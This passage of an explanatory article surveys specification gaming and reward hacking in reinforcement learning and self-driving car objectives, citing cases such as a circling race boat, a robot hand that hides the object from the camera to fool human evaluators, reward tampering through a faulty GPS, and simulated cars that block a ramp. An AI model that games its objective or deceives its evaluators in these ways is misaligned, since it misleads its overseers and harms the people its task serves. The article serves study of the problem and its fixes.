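# Specification gaming in reinforcement learning, and self-driving cars that minimise a programmed collision risk

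## What specification gaming is, and where a self-driving car has an objective

Specification gaming is behaviour that meets an artificial system's stated objective without achieving what its designers wanted. Suppose engineers train a car's software to make progress towards its destination but leave passenger comfort out of the objective. The software may then learn to accelerate and brake harshly, which gets the car there sooner but makes the trip uncomfortable. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2022) use this hypothetical car in *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving* to illustrate that a system does not account for outcomes its designers leave out of its objective.

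Many of the known cases of specification gaming come from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical feedback. Its terms apply to self-driving cars with few changes.

### Reward, return and what they stand in for

An agent is the program that acts. At each step it observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a reward, which is a number that a reward function computes from the state, the action and the state that follows. The agent's policy is the rule by which it picks an action in each state. The sum of the rewards over one run, for instance one drive, is the return. Since traffic and lights differ from day to day, the same policy earns different returns on different drives, and learning algorithms look for the policy with the highest average, the expected return. In the notation of Knox and colleagues, slightly shortened:

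J(π) = E[G(τ)], where G(τ) = Σₜ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

Here π is the policy and τ is one run it produces. R is the reward function, sₜ and aₜ are the state and the action at step t, and G(τ) is the return. E is the average over all the runs the policy might produce, given where runs begin and how the surroundings respond.

In an invented example, the uncomfortable car gets a reward of −1 for every minute on the road. A gentle policy takes ten minutes when the lights are green and fourteen when they are red, and each happens half the time, so its expected return is −12. A harsh policy takes eight or twelve minutes, so its expected return is −10. A flawless learning algorithm will choose the harsh policy because its expected return is higher.

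Planning software minimises a cost, which is equivalent to maximising a reward equal to the negative of that cost. "Objective" here means either a reward or a cost.

The minutes in the example are a proxy, a measurable quantity that engineers optimise in place of what people really want. The true objective is what the designers or the affected people want, whether or not anyone can write it down. Nobody has written it down for driving. The considerations Knox and colleagues list are progress, time, collisions, obedience to the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience and the effects on everyone outside the car. The people with a stake include passengers, cyclists, residents and regulators, and the right weights for these considerations may differ between regions. Knox and colleagues also looked for research on how to measure whether a given formula serves all these interests,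 and found none. So designers use quantities that usually go along with good driving, such as closeness to the centre of the lane. Goodhart's law describes the risk in doing this. Once people turn a measure into a target, it stops being a good measure, because strong optimisation finds the cases where it no longer tracks what it stood for.

### The definition, and an objection to the name

Specification gaming is behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". This standard definition comes from *Specification gaming* (2020), by Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. One of their examples is a simulated robot arm that had to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The agent's reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face. Instead of lifting the red block onto the blue one, which is fairly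 hard, the agent collected the reward by turning the red block upside down, which put the bottom face on top.

Krakovna and colleagues attribute specification gaming to the task specification, not the learning algorithm. They use "specification" broadly, to include the training environment and reward shaping, which is extra reward that designers give for intermediate behaviour to make learning easier. In one case, a shaping reward led a simulated racing boat to go round in circles. Better algorithms do not solve this problem and may make it worse, since a weaker one might never have found the trick with the block.

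A surprising solution may be specification gaming or it may be brilliant, and Krakovna and colleagues concede that they have no objective way to tell which. The Go program AlphaGo, for example, played a brilliant move that no expert expected and that proved pivotal in the game. An earlier collection of cases, *Specification gaming examples in AI*, uses the term only for behaviour that is clearly a hack and leaves out solutions that are merely poor.

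Knox and colleagues object to the term "specification gaming" and its common synonym "reward hacking" because they "implicitly and unfairly blame the agent for correctly optimizing a flawed utility function". (A utility function is a formula that scores a whole run.) They prefer to speak of learnable loopholes. They agree with Krakovna's group on the cause, but their wording usefully directs the designer's attention to the objective. To test an objective, they suggest that the designer take a run that contains the unwanted behaviour, change it just enough to remove that behaviour, and compute both returns. If the run with the unwanted behaviour scores higher, the objective probably has a loophole. The harsh drive above is an example, scoring −10 against −12. They also cite an observed case, a racing-game car that Jaritz and colleagues trained with a reward for staying near the middle of the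 track. The car kept to the middle even where a better line was available.

### Two neighbouring failures

A system can also go wrong when its objective is correct. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent in a simulated three-dimensional world that had to visit coloured spheres in an order it did not know beforehand. It received a positive reward for each correct sphere and a negative reward for each wrong one. During training, an "expert" bot visited the spheres in the right order, and the agent learned to follow it. The researchers then replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that visited them in a wrong order. The agent followed the anti-expert too, steering skilfully round the obstacles but receiving repeated penalties, although it could observe them.

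The reward was correct. In training, following the partner produced the same behaviour as visiting the spheres in the right order, and the agent learned to follow the partner. Shah and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent stays competent in a new setting but pursues a goal other than the intended one. When they flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck, which they class as a failure of capability rather than goal misgeneralisation.

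For a car, the difference determines what needs fixing. Software trained only behind law-abiding drivers might learn to follow the vehicle in front, and then follow one through a red light. If its reward already penalised running red lights, rewriting the reward would not help. The software would need training in traffic where the vehicle in front sometimes breaks the law.

In reward tampering, an agent interferes with the process that computes its reward or with the information that process receives. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, describe a hypothetical self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver. The bug lets the car appear to be at its destination without going there, so it stops driving. Here the agent corrupts the input to the reward function. In other examples it changes the function itself, for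 instance by rewriting the code.

Even that paper doesn't separate tampering from gaming consistently. Everitt and colleagues first distinguish reward tampering from gaming, but later call the corruption of inputs a specific kind of gaming. Krakovna and colleagues list tampering among the problems that anyone trying to solve specification gaming has to face. The most usable criterion is the one Everitt and colleagues give for inputs, that the agent tampers if it changes the relation between the world and the observations beyond the range the designers intended. A car changes what its cameras record whenever it turns a corner, but this is within the intended range. The car with the faulty GPS breaks the link between its actual location and the location it registers. The robot arm with the Lego blocks didn't tamper with anything, because the bottom face of the red block really was high up.

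### Four places for an objective in a car

Engineers commonly divide a self-driving car's software into three parts. Perception turns signals from cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) into a description of the objects, lanes and traffic lights around the car. Prediction estimates where other road users will go next. The planner compares possible trajectories and selects one, which the steering and brakes carry out.

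In early systems, each part was a collection of small models. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes separate models for detecting pedestrians, tracking cars and detecting when a light had turned green. Waymo, a robotaxi company that grew out of Google's self-driving car project, has since merged such models. Its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a design in which one large model perceives, predicts and generates trajectories, but its components still pass each other explicit descriptions of objects and roads, which other software can check. In a pure end-to-end system, a single neural network turns raw sensor data into steering commands, so there is no separate planner to inspect.

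How one would look for a gamed objective depends on where the objective is, and there are four candidates.

The most direct objective in a self-driving car is the planner's **cost function**. Throughout the journey, the planner scores every candidate trajectory by adding up terms such as nearness to other vehicles, hard braking and lost time, and the car follows the one with the lowest total. This objective can misfire even without any learning. If the formula gives too little weight to some kind of danger, a thorough search will tend to settle on trajectories that run that danger. Knox and colleagues treat designing cost functions as equivalent to designing rewards, and intend their checks for both.

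A **reinforcement-learning reward** is used earlier, during training. *World Engine* (2026), a framework that trains driving software in reconstructed traffic scenes, uses a reward with terms for safety (no collisions, safe distances), comfort (smooth acceleration) and progress along the route. The trained policy is then installed in the car, and the reward function can be left out. A flaw in the reward therefore appears on the road as a driving habit, and an engineer will not find a line of code in the car's software that is responsible for it.

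Engineers can also set **thresholds** by hand, such as a minimum gap to the vehicle ahead or a collision probability above which the car must brake. The closest thing in Waymo's public account is a separate onboard validation layer, which checks every trajectory the main model proposes against traffic law and hard physical limits. If a proposal breaks a limit or risks a collision, the layer acts as what Waymo calls "a hard backstop". Waymo says the layer is itself AI-based and does not say how many of its limits people set by hand. Unlike a cost function, a threshold treats a trajectory that barely clears it the same as one with a wide margin. A planner that saves time by cutting margins will therefore end up close to the limit, so whoever sets the threshold in effect decides how much risk the car takes.

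The remaining candidate, which is outside the car, is the **metric a company uses to choose** between versions of its software. The company keeps the versions that score well, and in that sense the metric is an objective even if no algorithm optimises it directly. Waymo's *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) lists the company's twelve criteria for approving a release. One is the predicted number of collisions per million miles, broken down by severity. Waymo estimates this number from actual collisions, simulated collisions and near misses, and compares it with a benchmark for human drivers and with its own earlier releases.

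Judged on that number alone, a car that stops whenever it is in doubt would do well. A separate criterion, impeded progress, covers improper stops, slowings and strandings, including what they are likely to add to the collision rate. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) explains that the company uses twelve criteria because no single metric can evaluate the safety of such a vehicle. Several measures, together with the judgement of a safety board, should be harder to satisfy by accident than one. But Favarò and colleagues leave the numerical targets out of the paper, so a reader cannot tell how many stranded cars would hold back a release with a good collision record.

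Waymo also uses an AI "Critic" to flag bad driving, arguing that the driving software would otherwise risk "grading its own homework". Waymo says the driver, the simulator and the Critic all derive from the same underlying model, so some of that risk remains. A blind spot in the model could affect both the driving and the Critic's assessment of it.

### Rules, imitation and reinforcement in current cars

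Companies describe their systems only in outline and have an interest in how they look, so it is hard to say how much of the driving on public roads comes from each method. According to the opening of *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (2025), most self-driving systems rely on hand-coded perception outputs and engineered driving rules. End-to-end systems usually use imitation learning, according to Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) in *RAD*, which means the network learns to reproduce what drivers did in recorded traffic. Such a network also has an objective, to match the recordings closely, but that objective need not include a term for collisions or risk. Gao and colleagues warn that the network may rely on things that merely accompany the right action, and that recordings do not react to what the car does. They propose reinforcement learning in a realistic simulation as the remedy.

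Waymo combines all three methods. It checks trajectories against rules, used to rely heavily on data from human drivers, and now trains its driver by reinforcement learning in simulation, with rewards and penalties. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) names Tesla, Wayve and Waabi as competitors developing end-to-end networks, which have less structure. It quotes Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president for onboard software, as saying that pure end-to-end systems did not meet the company's safety bar. Axios adds that the standard Waymo recommends to everyone also favours Waymo because of its head start, and that faster routes may still work.

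*World Engine* is the clearest recent account of reinforcement learning applied to near-production driving software. Its developers first trained a planning model to imitate more than 80,000 hours of real driving. They then picked out rare, dangerous situations, generated variations of them in simulation, and continued training the model on these with reinforcement learning. In an industrial simulator with over 10,000 scenarios, the collision rate fell by up to 45.5 per cent. In a road trial, the car drove 200 kilometres without a human having to take over, which is encouraging, but the distance is far too short to measure a crash rate. During the reinforcement stage, a penalty keeps the policy close to the one learned from the driving logs. The developers added it so that the car would not forget how to handle ordinary traffic, but it should also limit how far the policy can stray to exploit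 a flaw in the reward.

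## The classic cases: the circling boat, the deceptive claw and the simulated monsters

The best-known cases of specification gaming come from games and simulated robots, where odd behaviour is harmless and easy to film. In a boat race, the agent earned reward for the wrong thing. The people judging a robot hand could not properly see what it was doing, so the measurement failed. An agent learning to dodge monsters in the video game Doom trained in a faulty simulation of the game. These problems need different fixes, since correcting a reward formula does not help when a camera is badly placed.

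### The boat that never finished

CoastRunners is a video game about a boat race. Most players understand that they should finish quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route and does not directly reward progress round the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that the company's researchers trained to maximise this score. They had assumed that the score would reflect the aim of finishing the race, and had included the game in an internal benchmark for reinforcement learning on racing games.

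The agent found an isolated lagoon with three targets that reappear some time after a boat knocks them over. It went round in a large circle, timed to hit the targets just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, but it still scored 20 per cent higher on average than human players.

OpenAI adds that this strategy scores more than a boat can get by completing the course. This matters more for finding the cause than the comparison with people does. If completing the course had scored higher, we could have blamed the algorithm for missing it, and more training might have helped. Because circling scored higher, a better algorithm would only have circled more efficiently. Knox and colleagues suggest comparing the return of a bad run with that of a corrected one. This test would have exposed the problem before any training,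 but only if someone had already thought of circling in the lagoon.

The layout of the course mattered as much as the scoring rule. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of anecdotes about surprising AI behaviour, think it unlikely that the agent would have learned to circle if the targets had been elsewhere or if there had been no lagoon. Rewards along a track can also work well. Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, trained a simulated racing car with a reward for visiting as many tiles of the track as possible in the least time. Their car averaged 906 points over 100 random trials, above the 900 that counts as solving the task. Driving over the same tiles again does not add to the number visited, whereas the targets in CoastRunners reappeared, so a boat could keep scoring without advancing along the course.

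Mikayel Samvelyan, one of the designers of a research version of the strategy game StarCraft II, told Dharna and colleagues about a similar case. The designers rewarded agents for damaging enemy units, measured as a loss of hit points or shield points. Units of the Protoss, one of the game's races, regenerate their shields over time. The agents learned to hold back when they could have destroyed such a unit, wait for its shield to recover, and shoot the shield down again.

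Designers often know that such a reward is imperfect but have little choice. In the dungeon game NetHack, a player has to fetch an amulet from the bottom level and return to the surface. Agents succeed so rarely that they would learn nothing if they were rewarded only for this. Researchers therefore commonly use the game's score, which goes up for killing monsters, collecting gold and descending. In a 2021 competition, many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels and killed monsters.

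The agent that turned over a Lego block instead of stacking it exploited a missing condition. Krakovna and colleagues sketch a fuller specification, in which the red block's top face must be above its bottom face and its bottom face must line up with the top of the blue block. Both conditions are obvious once someone has seen the block lying upside down, but easy to leave out before that.

OpenAI suggested several remedies. The agent could imitate human players, most of whom would try to finish the race. People could evaluate its runs. Or the agent could learn from many similar games what a racing game normally rewards. OpenAI saw a danger in this last idea that is relevant to real driving. An agent trained on games that only slightly penalised leaving the road might conclude that leaving the road matters little in a setting where the stakes are higher.

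### Why going round in circles pays

Circling is an old problem in reward shaping. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, taught an agent to balance a bicycle and then ride it to a goal. As researchers usually retell it, an early version of the reward function rewarded the agent for moving towards the goal but did not penalise it for moving away, so the agent rode in circles near its starting point.

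To see why this would happen, suppose the goal is 100 metres away. The agent gets one point for every metre it moves closer, loses none for moving away, and gets 50 points for arriving, which ends the run. Riding straight there earns 100 + 50 = 150 points. Riding in a circle that takes the bicycle 20 metres closer to the goal and then 20 metres back earns 20 points. After eight circles the agent has 160 points, more than it would get by riding straight to the goal, and it can keep circling for as long as the run lasts.

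To fix this, the designer charges a point for every metre lost. A circle now earns 20 − 20 = 0 points. The straight ride still earns 150, and so does a ride that starts with 20 metres in the wrong direction, because it loses 20 points and then gains 120 on the way to the goal. The agent still gets feedback at every step, but the total of the shaping points depends only on where the ride starts and ends.

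Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved in general that adding shaping rewards of a certain form leaves the best policy unchanged. The designer gives every state a number, called its potential, and the shaping reward for a step is the potential after the step minus the potential before it. In the example, the potential is minus the distance to the goal, so it is −100 at the start and 0 at the goal. An agent that returns to its starting point earns no net shaping reward, just as a walker who does so has climbed exactly as far as they have descended, whatever the route.

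Many learning algorithms also discount, which means that they multiply a reward by a factor γ, slightly below 1, for every step of delay, so that early rewards count for more. The lecture notes *Inverse RL* give the safe form for this case:

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here F is the shaping reward, Φ is the potential, s is the state before the step, a is the action and s′ is the state after it. Over a run of n steps, the discounted shaping rewards add up to

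γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

because whatever one step adds for reaching a state, the next step subtracts for leaving it. In a run that never ends, the first term shrinks to zero. Every policy then receives −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting point.

Standing still earns the bicycle no more shaping reward in total than riding to the goal, although looking at single steps can suggest a new loophole. With γ = 0.9, a bicycle standing still 100 metres from the goal gets 0.9 × (−100) + 100 = 10 points at every step. Later points count for less, so the total is 10 + 9 + 8.1 + … = 100. A ride to the goal also collects exactly 100 points of discounted shaping, since the potential at the goal is 0. The difference between the two therefore comes from the reward for arriving.

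Ng and colleagues also proved that the condition is necessary. If an added reward doesn't meet it, the best policy under the new objective may do poorly at the original task, unless the designer can make further assumptions about the environment. They traced some well-known "bugs" in reward shaping to such rewards. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the result by characterising all the changes to a reward that preserve the best policies.

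The theorem protects the original objective but cannot improve it. Krakovna and colleagues treat the targets in CoastRunners as a badly designed shaping reward, but by OpenAI's account the score did not directly reward progress round the course. If the designers had put the target points into the safe form, the boat would have gained nothing by circling, but it would still have had no incentive to finish, so they would also have had to add a reward for finishing. In StarCraft, the designers could have subtracted reward whenever an enemy shield recovered, so that the agents gained nothing by waiting. The theorem also applies only to the best policy and does not guarantee that a learning algorithm will find it.

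### The hand in front of the camera

If formulas are so easy to get wrong, designers can ask people instead. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, built a system that learns its reward from human choices. A person watches two clips of the agent's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and picks the better one. A neural network, the reward model, learns to give each step in a clip a number, so that the clips people prefer get the higher totals. If two clips have totals R₁ and R₂, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first is

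P = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

If two clips have equal total estimated rewards, the reward model predicts a 50 per cent chance that a person will prefer the first. If the totals are 2 and 1, it predicts a chance of about 73 per cent. Training adjusts the reward model until its predictions fit the choices people have made. Meanwhile, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy to maximise the estimated reward. The system also sends the person new pairs of clips, mainly pairs on which several versions of the reward model disagree.

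The method can teach behaviours that are hard to put into a formula. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which a person made in less than an hour. OpenAI's researchers spent two hours writing a backflip reward by hand and found the result much less elegant. In the racing game Enduro, an agent learned from roughly 1,300 comparisons to keep level with the other cars instead of overtaking them, though changes in the background still confused it.

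OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a post about the same research, describes the failure. A simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp an object, but it learned to place itself between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be holding it. The evaluators saw a flat picture from a single viewpoint and could not tell how far apart the hand and the object were. The researchers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

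The evaluators had the right goal, a grasp, and would have seen at once from the side that the hand was not holding the object. But the reward model learned from their choices, which depended on the picture. OpenAI writes that such policies "trick the evaluators", which may suggest more intention than is needed to explain the behaviour. The agent starts by moving at random. Presumably some early movements brought the hand in front of the object, the evaluators preferred those clips, and training made such movements more common.

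The case comes close to reward tampering, because the agent changed what the evaluators could see. But it left the camera and the software alone, and moving the hand in view of the camera was part of its task, so "gaming a poor measurement" is a more natural description.

People also cannot reward or punish what a clip does not show. The standard versions of the simulated robot tasks penalise large torques, the turning forces at the joints. Viewers cannot see these directly, so Christiano and colleagues removed the penalty before testing their method. This made the test of learning from people fair, but a robot trained this way might strain its motors without any evaluator objecting. Anyone judging self-driving cars from short clips would similarly miss a danger outside the frame.

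More feedback helps with some failures. When Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons only at the beginning of training, the reward model captured only part of the goal. In the table-tennis game Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence. Collecting comparisons throughout training lets people correct such behaviour when it appears. With the robot hand, more comparisons through the same camera would probably have repeated the mistake, because the evaluators' judgements were wrong.

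Automatic measurements can fail in the same way. Dharna and colleagues describe an agent that learned to play Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and craft tools. Its reward function checked whether a new item had appeared in the inventory. The agent found that it could make an item appear without crafting it by clicking on the item in the recipe book and quickly closing the inventory. It received the reward for these phantom items but could not use them, so it never got the crafting table it needed to make a pickaxe.

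In NetHack, agents were scored on whether they stood next to the Oracle, a character who lives several levels down. One agent achieved an unprecedented success rate of 40 per cent. Researchers looked at its runs and found that it stayed on the first level, where it killed and ate a yellow mould. This makes the player character hallucinate, so that every monster on the screen keeps changing its appearance at random. Often one of them eventually looked like the Oracle, and the reward function, which checked only the displayed character, registered a success. Rewarding an agent for reaching the real Oracle would have been reasonable.

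### The monsters that stopped shooting

Running a game or a physics simulation millions of times is slow, so researchers sometimes train an agent in a learned model of it, a neural network that predicts what will happen next. Ha and Schmidhuber did this with a scenario from Doom in which monsters on the far side of a room shoot fireballs that the agent has to avoid. The reward was the number of time steps the agent survived, up to a maximum of 2,100, or about a minute. An average above 750 over 100 runs counted as solving the task. The researchers wanted the agent to survive, and the real game measured survival correctly.

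The researchers first recorded 10,000 runs by an agent that acted at random. One network learned to compress each picture into a short list of numbers, and another learned to predict the next list and whether the agent would die. These predictions served as an imitation of the game. A small controller with 1,088 adjustable numbers practised in the imitation, and the researchers then tested it in the real game.

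In the first experiments, the controller found a way of moving that, in some runs, kept the simulated monsters from firing any fireballs. If a fireball began to form, the controller could move so that it vanished. This is not possible in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber explain that such a policy usually fails there because it leads the controller into situations unlike those in the training data, where the model's predictions are wrong. The controller also received the model's internal state as an input, which they compare to giving a player access to the game engine's memory.

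Ha and Schmidhuber tried to fix this by making the imitation less predictable, using a setting called the temperature that controls how much randomness goes into each prediction. They trained controllers at five temperatures and tested each one in 100 runs of the real game. The scores are average survival times, followed by their spread.

| Temperature | Score in the learned model | Score in the real game |
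|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |

An agent that acts at random survives for 210 steps in the real game. At the lowest temperature, the controller had a nearly perfect score in the model but did slightly worse than the random agent in the real game. At this setting the simulated monsters failed to fire whatever the agent did, so a controller could score highly without learning to dodge, and the whole gap can't be attributed to an exploit. The vanishing fireballs are better evidence of exploitation because the agent's own movements made them vanish, though Ha and Schmidhuber report them only for "some rollouts" and give no count.

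More randomness made the exploits harder to find, and at a temperature of 1.15 the controller did better in the real game than in the model. Its average of 1,092 beat the public leaderboard's best score of 820. Too much randomness made the model so difficult that the controller learned less. The best setting could not be picked from scores in the model alone, because those were highest where real performance was worst. It is easy to check a policy in a real video game, but driving software that trains in reconstructed traffic, like that of *World Engine*, eventually needs a road test.

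For more complicated tasks, Ha and Schmidhuber propose collecting new data in the real environment with the current policy, retraining the model on it, and repeating the process. The model then also learns about situations that the trained agent reaches but a random one does not.

Hand-written simulators have errors too. In one experiment that Dharna and colleagues describe, two teams of agents played hide-and-seek in a simulated playground with movable boxes and ramps. Each team received a reward for doing its job, so the objective was sound. At first the playground had no boundaries, and the hiders took hold of a wall and ran away behind it forever. After the researchers enclosed the area, the seekers learned to stand on a box and "surf" it to the hiders' shelter. This worked because the simulator let agents push themselves along whether or not they were touching the ground. The hiders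 found an angle at which they could push a ramp through the outer wall, so that the seekers could not use it.

Whether a case counts as a flaw in the environment or in the reward sometimes depends on how researchers fix it, as an example from StarCraft shows. In early experiments, agents learned to run out of the area where the training software controlled them. The game's built-in computer player then took over and fought competently for them. Rewards were rising, and the researchers thought training was going to plan until they looked at the behaviour. They changed the boundary so that the computer player no longer took over, which makes this a flaw in the environment. Dharna and colleagues remark that if the researchers had instead penalised the agents for leaving, the case would have counted as a flaw in the reward.

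Krakovna and colleagues argue that such cases are relevant to the real world, even though it has no simulator bugs. They see the underlying problem as a false assumption that the agent can exploit, and designers also make false assumptions about the real world. They give the hypothetical example of a traffic-optimising system whose designers never considered that the routing infrastructure might have software bugs.

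In a 2002 experiment, Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used an evolutionary algorithm, which keeps and varies the best designs in each round, to configure a physical circuit. The circuit was supposed to generate a steady 25 kilohertz signal, and the researchers had deliberately left out the capacitors engineers would normally use. One design received a near-perfect score without producing a stable signal of its own. It had become a radio receiver and was amplifying radio waves from nearby computers. The researchers had assumed that any signal would come from the circuit. They also measured the output for only two milliseconds, and the radio waves were steady enough over that time to hide the mistake.

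### Collected anecdotes as evidence

Much of what people know about specification gaming comes from catalogues of such stories. In 2018, Victoria Krakovna merged several existing lists into *Specification gaming examples in AI* and invited readers to submit more examples. By April 2020, she and her colleagues had around 60. That year, Joel Lehman and colleagues published a collection from artificial life and evolutionary computation, where such stories had mostly circulated informally.

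Dharna and colleagues call their collection a sequel to Lehman's. It contains 26 anecdotes from the work of more than 100 researchers. Sixteen are newly documented accounts by the scientists involved, and the rest come from papers, interviews and other public descriptions.

These figures do not show how many failures there were, because the 26 anecdotes include outright successes, such as AlphaGo's famous move. Twelve appear under reward hacking, and some of the others concern similar behaviour in language models. The catalogues are also not independent, since Krakovna and Lehman both co-wrote *AI Finds A Way*, and the boat and the robot hand appear both there and in the 2020 article by Krakovna's group.

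Retelling also introduces errors. Dharna and colleagues call CoastRunners an Atari game and place it in a well-known collection of Atari games for research, but OpenAI ran it in Universe, its own software for training and measuring agents. This error does not affect the lesson, but it is a reason to check the original reports.

Even so, a single well-documented case can prove that a sensible-looking objective can produce absurd behaviour. Some cases are also good evidence of the cause, because the researchers changed one thing and the behaviour stopped. One agent played Pokémon Red with a reward for seeing screens unlike any it had seen before. It left the first house and then stayed in one part of the starting town, where animated water, flowers and passers-by kept producing new pictures. When the developer, Whidden, raised the threshold for what counted as new, the agent began to explore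 the rest of the map. Adding depth cues for the robot hand's evaluators was a similar small experiment.

Other explanations are still guesses. In one project, a program applied disturbing forces to two robot agents during training, and its reward increased with the difference between their scores. It appeared to distinguish the two agents and apply stronger forces to one of them. The researchers never fully established how it told them apart.

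The catalogues do not establish how often specification gaming occurs. Dharna and colleagues call unexpected behaviour commonplace, and write that most experienced developers expect most reward functions to have exploitable loopholes. They may well be right, and the experience of so many researchers is some evidence. But they selected the anecdotes for being surprising, and nobody knows how many training runs produced none. Gaming could be rarer than the anecdotes suggest, because researchers whose agents behave as intended have no story to submit. It could also be more common, because researchers who find a loophole and quickly close it may not report it. The collection mostly leaves out tests that researchers staged to provoke bad behaviour, which makes the remaining cases more natural but does not show how common they are.

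The anecdotes also do not show whether more capable agents game their objectives more. The NetHack case suggests they do, since earlier algorithms had not discovered the hallucination trick. The researchers speculated that their agent explored the game more deeply and so came across rarer mechanics. In Minecraft, however, an agent that had first trained on the opening minutes of human games did not fall for the phantom items. Dharna and colleagues suggest that an agent that has learned to craft properly will abandon the trick even if it rediscovers it, because real tools lead to larger rewards later. To find out which effect is stronger, researchers have to choose the tasks in advance, train agents of different ability on each, and count even the runs in which nothing odd happens.

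## A merging car that stops on the ramp: when a good proxy turns bad

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested whether more capable agents exploit flawed objectives more. They wrote nine flawed objectives for four simulated environments, trained agents of different ability on them, and scored the agents on the true objectives, which were not used in training. Their results include the flawed objectives that did no harm, which a catalogue of surprising failures would leave out. The best-known case is about self-driving cars that have to merge onto a motorway.

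### Average speed and the blocked ramp

The experiment used Flow, which extends the popular traffic simulator SUMO. Most of the simulated cars followed a standard formula for human driving, in which a driver goes as fast as possible but slows down when too close to the car in front. A reinforcement learning policy drove the others, which had to join the motorway from a ramp. For each car it drove, the policy observed the position and speed of that car and of the cars directly ahead and behind, and set the car's acceleration.

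The true objective was to keep commutes short and acceleration low for all the traffic on this stretch of road. The proxy replaced commute time with the average speed of all vehicles, which seems reasonable because people usually get home sooner when traffic moves faster. Small neural networks learned to merge, which slowed the motorway traffic slightly. Larger networks learned to stop their cars on the ramp, so the motorway cars no longer had to make room for them. This raised the average speed but left the passengers on the ramp stuck.

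An invented example with 18 cars on the motorway and 2 on the ramp shows why this pays. If the ramp cars merge, the motorway cars travel at 26 metres per second and the ramp cars at 20, so the average speed is

(18 × 26 + 2 × 20) / 20 = 25.4

If the ramp cars stop, the motorway cars travel at 30 metres per second, and the average is

(18 × 30 + 2 × 0) / 20 = 27

Blocking the ramp scores higher, although two cars never arrive.

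Commute time gives the opposite ranking. Suppose every car has one kilometre to go. If the ramp cars merge, the motorway cars need about 38 seconds and the ramp cars 50, an average of just under 40 seconds. If the ramp cars stop, each motorway car saves about five seconds, but once the ramp cars have waited five minutes, the average is 60 seconds and still rising.

A stopped car can lower the average speed only by its own share, here 1 metre per second, but its commute gets longer for as long as it is stopped. The proxy would have worked with ten cars on the motorway and ten on the ramp, because merging would then give an average of 23 metres per second and blocking only 15. Here the motorway cars greatly outnumber the ramp cars, so the unwanted behaviour scores higher, as it did with the boat that circled for points.

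### Nine flawed objectives

Pan and colleagues distinguish three kinds of mistake. A designer may give the right considerations the **wrong weights**, for example by counting acceleration, a stand-in for carbon emissions, too lightly against commute time. A designer may also use the **wrong concept** to express the right idea, such as average speed instead of commute time. A proxy with the **wrong scope** measures only part of what matters. For example, a city that monitors speeds only on its motorways may push congestion onto local streets.

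The table lists all nine proxies. The last two columns show whether the true reward fell as the networks got larger, and whether it fell because of a sudden change in behaviour.

| Environment | Flaw in the proxy | Kind of mistake | True reward fell? | Sudden change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | Weights | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Weights | Yes | Yes |
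| Traffic | Uses speed instead of commute time | Concept | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near the merge | Scope | Yes | Yes |
| Covid-19 policy | Counts health costs too little | Weights | No | No |
| Covid-19 policy | Ignores political costs | Concept | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid (video game) | Counts smooth movement too little | Weights | No | No |
| Riverraid (video game) | Penalises shooting | Concept | No | No |
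| Insulin dosing | Uses health risk instead of cost | Concept | Yes | No |

Five of the nine proxies led to worse results on the true objective, four of them suddenly. Wrong weights did harm in one case out of four, and wrong concepts in three out of four. The difference makes some sense, because a proxy with the wrong weights still penalises every bad outcome a little. But nine proxies that the researchers designed themselves are too few to establish a rule, and we can't use them to estimate what share of real objectives would fail.

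Riverraid shows how a flawed proxy can be harmless. The player flies a plane over a river and scores points for destroying enemies. Pan and colleagues treated the game score as the true reward, but rewarded the agent for staying alive while shooting as little as possible. Larger networks shot less often, but they steered better and survived much longer, which also raised their game score because they passed more checkpoints. However, some agents found a bug that kept the plane at the start of the level while the simulation continued, which earned them a high proxy reward.

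Whether the insulin case is a failure depends on whose objective counts as the true one. Larger networks reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar more, but they also gave more insulin. Pan and colleagues compared the cost of insulin with the cost of emergency visits and found that the larger network's treatment was more expensive overall. They count this as a failure for a patient who needs the cheapest treatment, but a patient with good insurance might well prefer it. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) later reversed the roles in the same simulator, making health the true objective and the cost of insulin the dominant part of the proxy.

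### Capability and sudden changes

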